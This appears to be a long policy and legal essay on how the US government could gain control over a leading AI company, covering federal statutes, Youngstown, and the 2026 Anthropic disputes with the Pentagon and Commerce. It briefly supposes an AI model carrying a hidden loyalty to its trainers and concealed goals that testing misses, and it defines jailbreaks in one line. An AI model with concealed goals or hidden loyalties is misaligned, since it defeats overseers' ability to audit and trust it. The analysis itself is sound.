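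Anthropic's agents spend about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. Some of that waiting is for judgment that only people can supply, but some is for approvals the company chooses to require. Even with no improvement in the AI, a chief executive in a hurry could drop those approvals and accept more mistakes and less oversight.

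### Whom automation strengthens

Automation weakens some employees more than others. Junior people made up 27 percent of Anthropic's technical hires in early 2025, and that share has since fallen to 9 percent, even as the company tripled in size within a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Senior researchers with rare knowledge may become more valuable for a while, since each of them directs more AI labor. But there are fewer of them, and a chief executive can win over or replace 50 people more easily than 770. If AI later takes over their work as well, the company's leaders will no longer need their consent. A board would also be somewhat freer, since it could dismiss a popular chief executive without fearing that the research would leave with him.

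A government that seized the company would gain in much the same way, which Hallard accepts as the main objection to his own argument. He writes that a company that needs 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, while one run by 15 executives with largely automated research looks more like a defense contractor, which the US government has long known how to manage. The government can replace executives, investigate them or put its own people on the board. Hallard thinks the government may eventually get control by waiting, which he calls "nationalization by patience".

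Waiting also gives the company time to extend its lead, so the government might act too late. AI researchers might not work for whoever seized their company. In Hallard's scenario the model refuses some of the government's requests, and a model could also have a hidden loyalty to the people who trained it. A new owner would need specialists to find and remove such behavior, so a few of the company's old staff could keep their leverage after AI had taken over almost everyone else's work.

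## What US law lets the government do to an AI company

No federal statute lets a president take over an AI company as a whole. Congress has passed separate laws that let the executive branch have its orders filled first, take possession of a factory, block an export or keep an invention secret, and it wrote most of them with steel, radio, weapons or uranium in mind. A president who wanted to take control of a decisive AI lead would have to apply one of these laws to model weights, a data center or a group of researchers, and then defend that use in court.

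### The Defense Production Act

Title I of the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to fill a defense order before its other orders. He can do this without a declared emergency, as long as he considers the order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". A priority order to an AI company would give the government the same model as other customers, but first. Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, regards this power as well established because the government already uses it to buy software.

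Title I also lets the president require a company to accept a contract it can fulfill, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he sets. The government rationed copper and aluminum this way during the Korean War, but presidents have rarely allocated anything since. To control how a material is distributed across the civilian market, a president must also find that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that meeting defense needs in another way would cause appreciable hardship, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Allocation probably works better for compute than for models. Cloud companies already sell time on their chips, so an order to give that time to a defense project resembles an order to ship copper to a tank factory.

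Title VII of the Defense Production Act lets the government demand information from companies. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order, since rescinded, that made AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. Officials learn from such reports that a model exists and how well the company guards it, but they do not get the model itself.

A president trying to seize a lead could not use the Act's priority power to make anyone work for the government or stay at the company, because that power does not apply to employment contracts. The Act also no longer lets the government requisition property. Title II of the 1950 Act did, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending.

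Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, and it lapsed for several weeks in October and November 2025. On September 2, 2026, the president signed a stopgap spending bill (Smith 2026, *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*). The bill moved the Act's next expiry date from September 30 to December 11 (Senate Appropriations Committee 2026, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*). In October Trump announced that he would use the Act to spend $150 million on fuel production, CBS News reported. On December 3 Senate leaders were still negotiating a bill to follow the stopgap (Rosenberg and Rainey 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The Act is therefore in force in early December 2026, but most of it could lapse within days.

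If the Defense Production Act lapses, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts, though they can arguably still place priority orders under existing ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Four sections of the act stay in force, including the one that lets the government review foreign takeovers of American companies.

Congress may also narrow the Act when renewing it. A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to 2031 but let the president use Title I only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but as of August it had no Senate counterpart. Presidents can declare national emergencies fairly easily, so the change would mostly require a public step first rather than firmly limit the president's power.

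### An existing model or a new one

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argued in February 2026 that the reach of the Defense Production Act depends on what the government asks for. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was then threatening to use the Act against Anthropic. Officials might want an existing model without the company's contractual limits on its use, or they might want the company to retrain the model so that it stops refusing certain work.

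If the government wants the existing model, it can argue that the weights and abilities stay the same and only the terms of sale change. The allocation power supports this argument because it lets the president set conditions. The company can reply that its limits are part of what it sells, and that it offers no unrestricted version to anyone. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject a priority order from a buyer who will not meet its regular terms of sale, unless Commerce directs otherwise. Rozenshtein considers the dispute open, but says the broad allocation language arguably favors the government.

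Retraining looks much more like ordering a new product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, reports that some federal agencies believe they can force companies to accept contracts for products the companies do not normally make. Baker thinks that if Congress wanted to grant this power, it should have said so clearly. Courts have recently been unwilling to find vast powers in vague statutes. Rozenshtein cites the Supreme Court's decision against the core of Trump's emergency tariffs as an example. The government could answer that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology.

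The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple help it get into locked iPhones. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a general law about court orders. A federal magistrate judge in New York refused to order Apple to help, finding that Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The Defense Production Act gives the government a better starting point, because Congress did intend it to compel companies.

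A company with a decisive lead would probably use its strongest model only internally, and Rozenshtein's distinction does not settle that case. The model already exists, so the government would not be asking anyone to build it. But the company has never sold it, and under Baker's narrow reading the Act may not cover a product the company does not supply. The government would then have a weaker claim to the model it most wanted than to models already on sale.

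A company that received a disputed order would probably obey under protest, because defiance is a crime, and ask a court to suspend the order within days. Officials may not need to win in court, because, as Rozenshtein points out, a credible threat can change a company's behavior without any ruling on its legality.

### Seizing a plant

Two older laws let the government occupy a company's property. Under Section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, the law that governs the draft, the president can order goods that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces, or for the nuclear weapons program. If the company refuses or fails to deliver on time, he can take possession of its plant or "other facility" and run it to produce the goods. Title 10, the part of federal law on the armed forces, gives him a similar power during war or when war is imminent. It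 covers plants that make weapons or necessary military supplies, or could readily be converted to make them.

Neither law has an expiry date, and both require the government to pay fair compensation. No president has used either one on an AI company. A data center could well count as a "facility", but Section 18 covers "articles or materials", terms that don't fit software well. The government would also find it hard to show that Congress had authorized the purchase of a general-purpose model exclusively for the armed forces. Even a lawful seizure would only let officials run the site to fill the order, without giving them ownership of the company or the right to decide what its researchers develop next.

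Both powers also let the president seize property only if the company refuses an order. A company could therefore keep its data center by filling the order under protest and suing over the terms.

### Foreign dealings and exports

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is the basis for most US sanctions. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad. He can then freeze property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, or forbid dealings in it. He can take ownership of property only if it is foreign and the United States is in armed hostilities or has been attacked. Since January 2025, the Treasury has used the Act to restrict American investment in Chinese AI companies.

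The government could use the Act to stop an American company from serving customers in a hostile country, and Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Act is poorly suited to taking over the company itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Act exempts "informational materials", which might include a model and its answers. A president might argue that a company with foreign shareholders is property in which foreigners have an interest. If a court agreed, he could use the same argument against almost any large listed company, so judges have a reason to be wary of the argument.

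Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends controlled technology abroad, even without a declared emergency. It can do this privately by sending the company an "is-informed" letter. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). In June 2026 it sent one to Anthropic about its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Just Security called the letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered foreigners everywhere, including inside the United States.

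Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil can count as an export to that person's home country. Sending someone a model's weights probably counts as a release. The Harvard essay argues that letting someone use the model probably does not, because customers get answers without seeing the weights and Commerce has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce could reply that customers can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions. But people can also reverse engineer ordinary software from the version they run, and the rules do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner inside the country as an export.

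The Export Control Reform Act lets the government stop a company from sharing a model with foreigners, including foreign employees who work with the weights. It does not entitle officials to a copy of the model or let them control what Americans do with it inside the company.

### Secrecy, communications and the atomic model

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies when someone files for a patent. If a defense agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the patent office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret, even if the government had no part in it. Each order lasts up to a year in peacetime, and the office can renew it. Several thousand are in force at any time, but the public cannot tell whether any cover AI because their contents are secret. An AI company can avoid the law by keeping its methods as trade secrets instead of filing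 for patents. The government can also use any patented invention without permission and leave the owner to sue for payment, but that does not help it get model weights the company has kept private.

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close or take control of radio stations in a proclaimed national emergency, and wire communication facilities in war or under threat of war. The president must pay the owners. Roosevelt used it to control radio stations after Pearl Harbor, but nobody has used it on an AI company. It might let a wartime president cut the cables that connect a data center to its customers, or take over the network equipment inside, but it does not clearly cover the chips that train and run models. Researchers in the building could also keep working after the cables were cut.

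The Atomic Energy Act contains the broadest form of control. It defines "restricted data" as information on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, on making the material for them, and on using that material to produce energy. This information is secret from the moment it is created, even by someone who has never worked for the government, so lawyers call it "born secret". The 1946 version also made the government the sole owner of fissile material. Today the Act affects an AI model only if it contains or can produce restricted data.

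Congress could copy this approach by restricting model weights and training methods above some level of capability from the moment they are created, and requiring a license to hold them. That would also cover know-how, since a researcher who left for a rival would commit a crime by explaining a restricted method there. The restricted category would be much harder to define than the nuclear one, because uranium enrichment has few uses, while a better way to train a large model might also help a hospital read scans. The courts have also hardly tested the nuclear "born secret" rule. In 1979 a judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the rule is constitutional.

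### Bills that mention nationalization

One bill before Congress would have the government study nationalization as an option. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. It would have the energy secretary run a program to test advanced AI systems and develop options for government oversight if superintelligence seemed likely, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", according to Congress.wiki's copy. The secretary would send Congress a recommendation for federal oversight within 360 days. The bill would not itself authorize the government to take anything.

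The bill's disclosure rule would have a more immediate effect. According to Reason (2025), developers would have to give the energy secretary their code, training data and model weights on request, and would be fined $1 million a day if they deployed a system without complying. None of the existing laws described above gives an official such a clear right to the weights. The bill was still a proposal in February 2026, when AGORA, a database of AI laws, collected its copy. It will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

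Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would prohibit superintelligent systems and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. The agency would oversee the destruction of any superintelligence, and courts could dissolve companies that broke the ban, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). The government would thus try to prevent anyone from holding the lead. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

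### Youngstown and the president's own power

A president might try to act without a statute, as Harry Truman did during the Korean War. On April 8, 1952, with steelworkers about to strike, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills, relying on his general powers as president and commander in chief. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf. A district judge ruled against the seizure three weeks later, but higher courts let the government keep the mills during the appeal. On June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that Truman had no authority to take them.

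Courts still use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which compares what the president did with what Congress wanted. A president has the most power when Congress has authorized his action. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and the result may depend on events. He has the least power when he acts against the will of Congress, and can then win only if the Constitution gives him a power that Congress cannot limit. Jackson put Truman in this last category because Congress had written other procedures for seizures and Truman had not followed them.

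A priority order for a model already on sale would be in Jackson's strongest category. An executive order seizing an entire AI company would probably be in the weakest, since Congress let the requisition power expire in 1953 and attached conditions to the plant-seizure laws. The president's lawyers could argue that Congress has never decided how to handle superintelligence, which would put the seizure in the zone of twilight. They could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court let the president suspend private claims against Iran although no statute specifically allowed it, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements. But those settlements were with foreign governments, and seizing a company's property at home would be much closer to seizing the steel mills.

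The government lost *Youngstown*, but it held the mills for 55 days. At the tenfold research speed imagined earlier, 55 days would produce about as much progress as a year and a half at the old pace. A court could later order the government to return the data center and destroy its copies of the weights, but it could not undo what officials had already done with the model.

### Compensation and speech

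Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Courts usually base the amount on what a willing buyer would have paid. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can count as property, so a company could claim payment for its model weights as well as its buildings. Compensation for a leading AI company could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. But the government does not have to pay before it takes the property, and owners can sue afterward. That expense might make Congress hesitate, but it would do little to slow a president who already had a statute to rely on.

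A company ordered to retrain its model could also rely on the First Amendment. Rozenshtein describes the argument that, if decisions about training are editorial choices, forcing Anthropic to remove its model's limits on mass surveillance would make it express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some decisions about what an algorithm shows people are protected expression, but several justices questioned how far that principle goes. The government would argue that a model sorting drone footage is equipment, and that changing it is no more speech than changing a radar. The company's case is stronger for a chatbot's political answers, and the government's is stronger for target lists, which look far less like speech.

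The compelled-speech objection protects the company only from having to do the retraining itself. If officials lawfully obtained the weights, their own staff could remove the refusals, and the company could no longer claim that it had been forced to speak.

### One company within a week

Suppose the president decides on a Monday in early December 2026 that he wants one company's newest model, its data center and its engineers by the following Monday. The country is not at war with a major power, the company owns its data center, and its chief executive refuses to cooperate.

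| Law | Weights | Data center | Engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Priority use of models on sale; a copy of the file only on a disputed reading | Priority use of the chips, but not the building | No power to make them work |
| Plant-seizure clauses | Perhaps access to a copy on the site | Possession, if the company refuses a valid military order | No power to make them work |
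| Export Control Reform Act | Can keep them from foreigners | No | Can bar foreign staff from the weights |
| Emergency Economic Powers Act | Can block foreign dealings in them | Can block foreign dealings | No |
| Invention Secrecy Act | No | No | Can silence them about inventions in patent filings |
| Section 706 | No | Can cut network links in war or under threat of war | No |
| Atomic Energy Act | Only if they contain nuclear data | No | Can forbid them to share nuclear data |

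His best chance of getting the model is a Defense Production Act order that same Monday, backed by a Commerce directive forbidding the company to reject it. If the company obeys under protest, the government could be using the commercial model on the company's servers within days. An order for the weights themselves, or for an unreleased model, would reach a judge the same week, and the judge might block it. None of the existing laws in the table clearly lets him demand the weights.

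The president could get time on the chips the same way. He could seize the building if the company refused a valid order for military goods, but the company could prevent that by filling the order. The government could also take a data center under ordinary condemnation law, which it uses to buy land for roads and bases, but only if Congress has authorized the purchase. Even if the president took the building, he would still need a readable copy of the weights.

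No law lets the government force an AI company's engineers to keep working there. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labor, and during the Second World War, even the law on strikes at plants the government had seized left individual workers free to quit. The president could offer the engineers money to stay or put pressure on those who need visas.

By the second Monday he might therefore have part of the compute and share authority over the model's use, while the company would still hold the weights and direct the research. Congress could change that quickly. It passed the Emergency Banking Act in a single day in March 1933, and a similar law could give him the weights and the data center in exchange for compensation. To conscript the engineers, Congress would have to revive the draft. The Supreme Court upheld the draft in 1918, but the government has had no authority to call anyone up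 since 1973.

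## How Washington used its powers on Anthropic in 2026

The US government tried twice in 2026 to control what Anthropic did with its models. The Pentagon wanted the company to drop its limits on military use. Anthropic refused and went to court over the penalties that followed. In June the Commerce Department ordered it to keep two new models from foreigners, and Anthropic obeyed within hours.

### The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses

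Anthropic was the first frontier company to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Its terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without human control. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, with both limits in place.

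The fullest account of what happened next comes from Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who set out the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). In fall 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on surveillance and autonomous killing. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without supervision and that existing law had not foreseen what AI could do with information about Americans. On January 9 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract.

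Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Lin later observed that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

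Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. The State Department, the Treasury and several other agencies began removing Claude within days. More than 100 corporate customers told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it.

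Hegseth signed the formal designations on March 3 under two procurement laws, and Anthropic received the notices the next day. Section 3252 of Title 10 covers the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a national security system, while Section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers risk from "any person". On the morning of March 4, the day after Hegseth signed, Michael was still sending Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

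### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Anthropic's limits on how the Pentagon used its model were mainly contractual. Once the model had been supplied to the Pentagon or its main contractor, Anthropic had no access to it and could not read the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or switch it off. If officials had used Claude Gov to watch Americans on a large scale, they would have broken a contract, but Anthropic might never have found out. The model might also have refused some requests because of its training.

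Michael justified the designation in a four-page memo dated March 2, arguing that Anthropic could interfere anyway and might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could reach a deployed model. It argued instead that the company could secretly alter a model before delivery to reflect its own moral views. Lin replied that the memo did not discuss why the Pentagon's tests of each new model would fail to catch this. But testing can miss a concealed goal, as it did in the 2025 auditing experiment for the team that could only send questions to the model.

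The Pentagon also objected to a conversation on December 4, 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said that officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits, which he described as an approval role in military operations. He added that an Anthropic executive, in a remark to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Amodei had since told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

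Michael's complaint does point to a real difficulty, because a commander who needs an exception during an attack cannot wait for a company's lawyers. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a company may turn down the military's business, but may not become part of its systems while keeping a private veto over lawful operations. Anthropic could answer that it had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, but the institute's argument is more convincing when switching is slow. According to a CNBC report relayed by Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the military used Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed.

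### Two courts and two designations

On March 9 Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation in Lin's court in San Francisco and the Section 4713 designation in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Lin's March 26 injunction suspended the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the Section 3252 designation, but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

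The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in how the military obtains AI during a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic could therefore keep selling to other agencies, but Pentagon contractors still had to keep Claude out of their Pentagon work. The Justice Department did not defend everything in Hegseth's announcement and said that contractors could use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*.

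The government kept seeking Anthropic's help during the lawsuits. On April 7 the company announced that it would share Mythos, a new model unusually good at finding software weaknesses, for defensive work. News outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were deploying it, and Amodei met senior White House officials on April 17 to discuss working together. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". In February Hegseth had said he could do without Claude because other companies would take its place, but officials were less willing to do without Mythos, which had few substitutes.

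Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27, six months after the announcements. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. Michael's memo tied the increased risk to Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have reached the same view if Anthropic had refused in silence. But the Pentagon had worked under the same limits since it began using Claude, and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance in the meantime. And if the government feared secret tampering, Anthropic's acceptance of the contract terms would not have removed that fear. Lin also held that Section 3252 did not cover Anthropic, and she permanently blocked the government's measures. She did not suggest that the Pentagon had to buy from the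 company.

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on September 25, ruling two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with Judge Gregory Katsas writing for the majority. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions to it, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that the words about sabotage and malice limited the whole definition to suppliers with bad motives. The majority instead read "manipulate" to include training a model to refuse certain tasks, whatever the company's reasons. It also accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reasoning that the law does not treat a contractor's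 open and honest enforcement of its restrictions as that kind of risk.

The majority relied on Anthropic's control over training, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The government no longer claimed that the company could alter a deployed model, but Anthropic had trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. The court considered that enough. On this reading, almost any AI supplier could qualify as a supply chain risk, since they all decide how their models behave. In practice, the government would probably use the law only against companies whose limits it dislikes. A company that wants defense contracts now has a reason to train fewer refusals into its models, even though no official has ordered it to.

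Critics doubt that Congress meant this. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). On November 18, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

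Until it does, contractors have to treat the ban as binding, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's stock market debut, Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk.

### The export letter of June 12

While both lawsuits were pending, the Commerce Department used a different power. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it sent the company an is-informed letter requiring a license before giving any foreign national, even one inside the United States, access to either model. Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, within hours.

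Anthropic had no quick way to tell which users were foreigners. A typical online account records an email address and a payment card, which do not show citizenship. Business customers are even harder to check, because a hospital in Ohio that uses Claude may employ a Canadian nurse. Anthropic could build citizenship checks and ask its business customers to do the same, but that would take longer than an afternoon. Export law also allows civil penalties for unintended violations, so leaving the models on and trying to block most foreigners would have been risky.

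The government has no general power to order an AI company to withdraw a product from Americans, and Commerce had not formally asked for that. Commerce got the same result by restricting one group of users the company could not identify. The method would work less well a second time if companies verified citizenship in advance, though customers who value their privacy would be worse off.

The letter also applied the same restriction to Anthropic's foreign employees, so they needed a license to work with models that some of them may have helped build. American employees could still use the models for research, but a ban like this could quickly disrupt research at a company that depends on foreign staff, without the government having to seize anything.

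Commerce sent the letter without interagency review, an important step in which departments such as State, Defense and Energy can examine and object to a proposed control. A few officials in one department could therefore take two leading models off the market. A government has to follow its own procedures for its decisions to be more careful than a chief executive's. Supporters of state control often assume they would be, because more people have to agree.

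Officials, Anthropic and the press have given differing accounts of the motive. One explanation is a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets a model past its safeguards, which fits the report that Amazon had warned officials about a weakness in Fable 5. A rule based on nationality does not address that danger well, because an American could exploit a jailbreak as easily as a foreigner, but Commerce may simply have used the fastest power it had.

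The other explanation is that Anthropic had refused to give the government access it wanted. An export letter costs the company money every day it is in force, and officials could offer to withdraw it in exchange for access. The Pentagon had similarly threatened penalties in February to change a contract. That doesn't prove this explanation, because a different department was acting this time and the government might have had a genuine security concern.

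Commerce withdrew the letter on June 30, after 18 days. That does not establish why Commerce sent it, because Anthropic could have fixed a weakness or reached an agreement over access in that time. The withdrawal also left open whether letting someone use a model counts as an export.

### What the government gained

Measured by the four decision rights, the government gained most over release and use.

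| Decision right | Dispute over military use | Export letter |
|---|---|---|
| Custody of the weights | Nothing new: the Pentagon already ran Claude Gov on its own systems | Nothing |
| Control of the compute | Nothing | Nothing |
| Direction of the research | No retrained model | Foreign staff needed a license to work with two models for 18 days |
| Authority over release and use | Kept Claude out of Pentagon contracts, but did not get Anthropic to drop its limits | Stopped both models for all customers for 18 days |

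Anthropic could resist in February because the government was acting as a customer. A supplier may refuse a customer's terms, and the worst lawful result is usually that it loses the business. Hegseth went further, and Lin could undo much of what he did. In June the government was acting as a regulator, and willfully disobeying an export order is a crime. Several of Anthropic's winning claims against the Pentagon had relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging federal agencies, but Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from that law. The company could still have argued that the letter violated the Constitution, but it would have had to obey while it waited for a judge to rule.

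Anthropic's legal victories were slow compared with the letter. It won an injunction 17 days after suing, but agencies had already removed Claude from their systems. The final judgment came five months later and did not restore its Pentagon work.

On February 24, Hegseth threatened to issue an order under the Defense Production Act, the power most likely to have produced a changed model, but he blacklisted Anthropic instead. He could do so because he had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. If a company had a decisive lead, the government would have no comparable supplier. Blacklisting that company would deprive the military of the best model and leave the company free to keep improving it, so officials would have a much stronger reason to try to compel it.

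An export letter would not solve that problem either. At the tenfold research speed imagined earlier, Anthropic's American staff could have made six months of progress at the old pace during the 18 days when nobody outside the company could use the models. Anthropic would still have lost its income from the models, and might have offered officials some access to get it back. A company that was already rich, or that planned to use its lead without selling anything, would have had less reason to bargain.

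## State control without ownership

Nationalization means that the state takes ownership of a company or its assets. In soft nationalization, the company stays in private hands while the state gradually gains decision rights over it. AI policy researchers began using the term "soft nationalization" in 2024 to predict how the United States would deal with its leading AI companies. They expected officials to combine smaller measures, such as security rules, limits on who may use a model, vetting of staff and purchases of shares. They expected officials to add stronger measures as new dangers alarmed them, and to take full ownership only as a last resort.

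The prediction assumes that Washington mainly wants control over a few matters, such as cyberattacks, weapons and China's access to technology. It can get that control without buying companies worth more than a trillion dollars and running their ordinary business. Critics object that a government convinced that superintelligence was near would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles to ownership, or would add so many controls that ownership hardly mattered. Supporters answer that politics moves slowly, and that officials would probably spend two to five years trying weaker measures first. That answer assumes a slow takeoff, because at the tenfold research speed imagined earlier, a company would make 20 years of progress in the first two years.

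### The June order

Under an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026, an AI company can give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to qualify. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rules out its use as authority for a compulsory license or permit.

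An early draft of the order would have made the reviews mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, and a later one set the window at 90 days. Trump called off a planned signing in May because he worried that the order would hurt the United States in its AI race with China, as Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence* reported. Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model led officials to write an order, as the theory of soft nationalization predicts, but they weakened it during drafting.

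The White House executive order on AI and cybersecurity gives the government a small share of authority over model releases. Officials can examine a model early and help choose its first users, though Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the order has no criteria for choosing them. Companies don't have to take part. The 30-day period for early access comes before a planned release, so the process would never reach a company that used its model only internally.

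Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the arrangement voluntary in form but stresses the machinery it creates, including the classified tests. A later president or Congress could make the same reviews compulsory without first building that machinery. Outsiders know little about how the arrangement works. Leading companies had not seen the details before a White House briefing in early August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, and the White House still had not published the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

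Companies may also be less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the government's role in early access against companies they were in conflict with. Commerce's export letter reached Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order, so any company considering opting out of the reviews now knows how quickly the government can stop its sales.

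### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and let an independent board committee oversee the results. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explains.

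The Accord gives the government none of the four decision rights, since the auditors and internal teams report to each company's board. Its promises cover models in training, which the June reviews would cover only if a company volunteered them. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the companies that supply compute to OpenAI and Anthropic, made no promises, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the signing.

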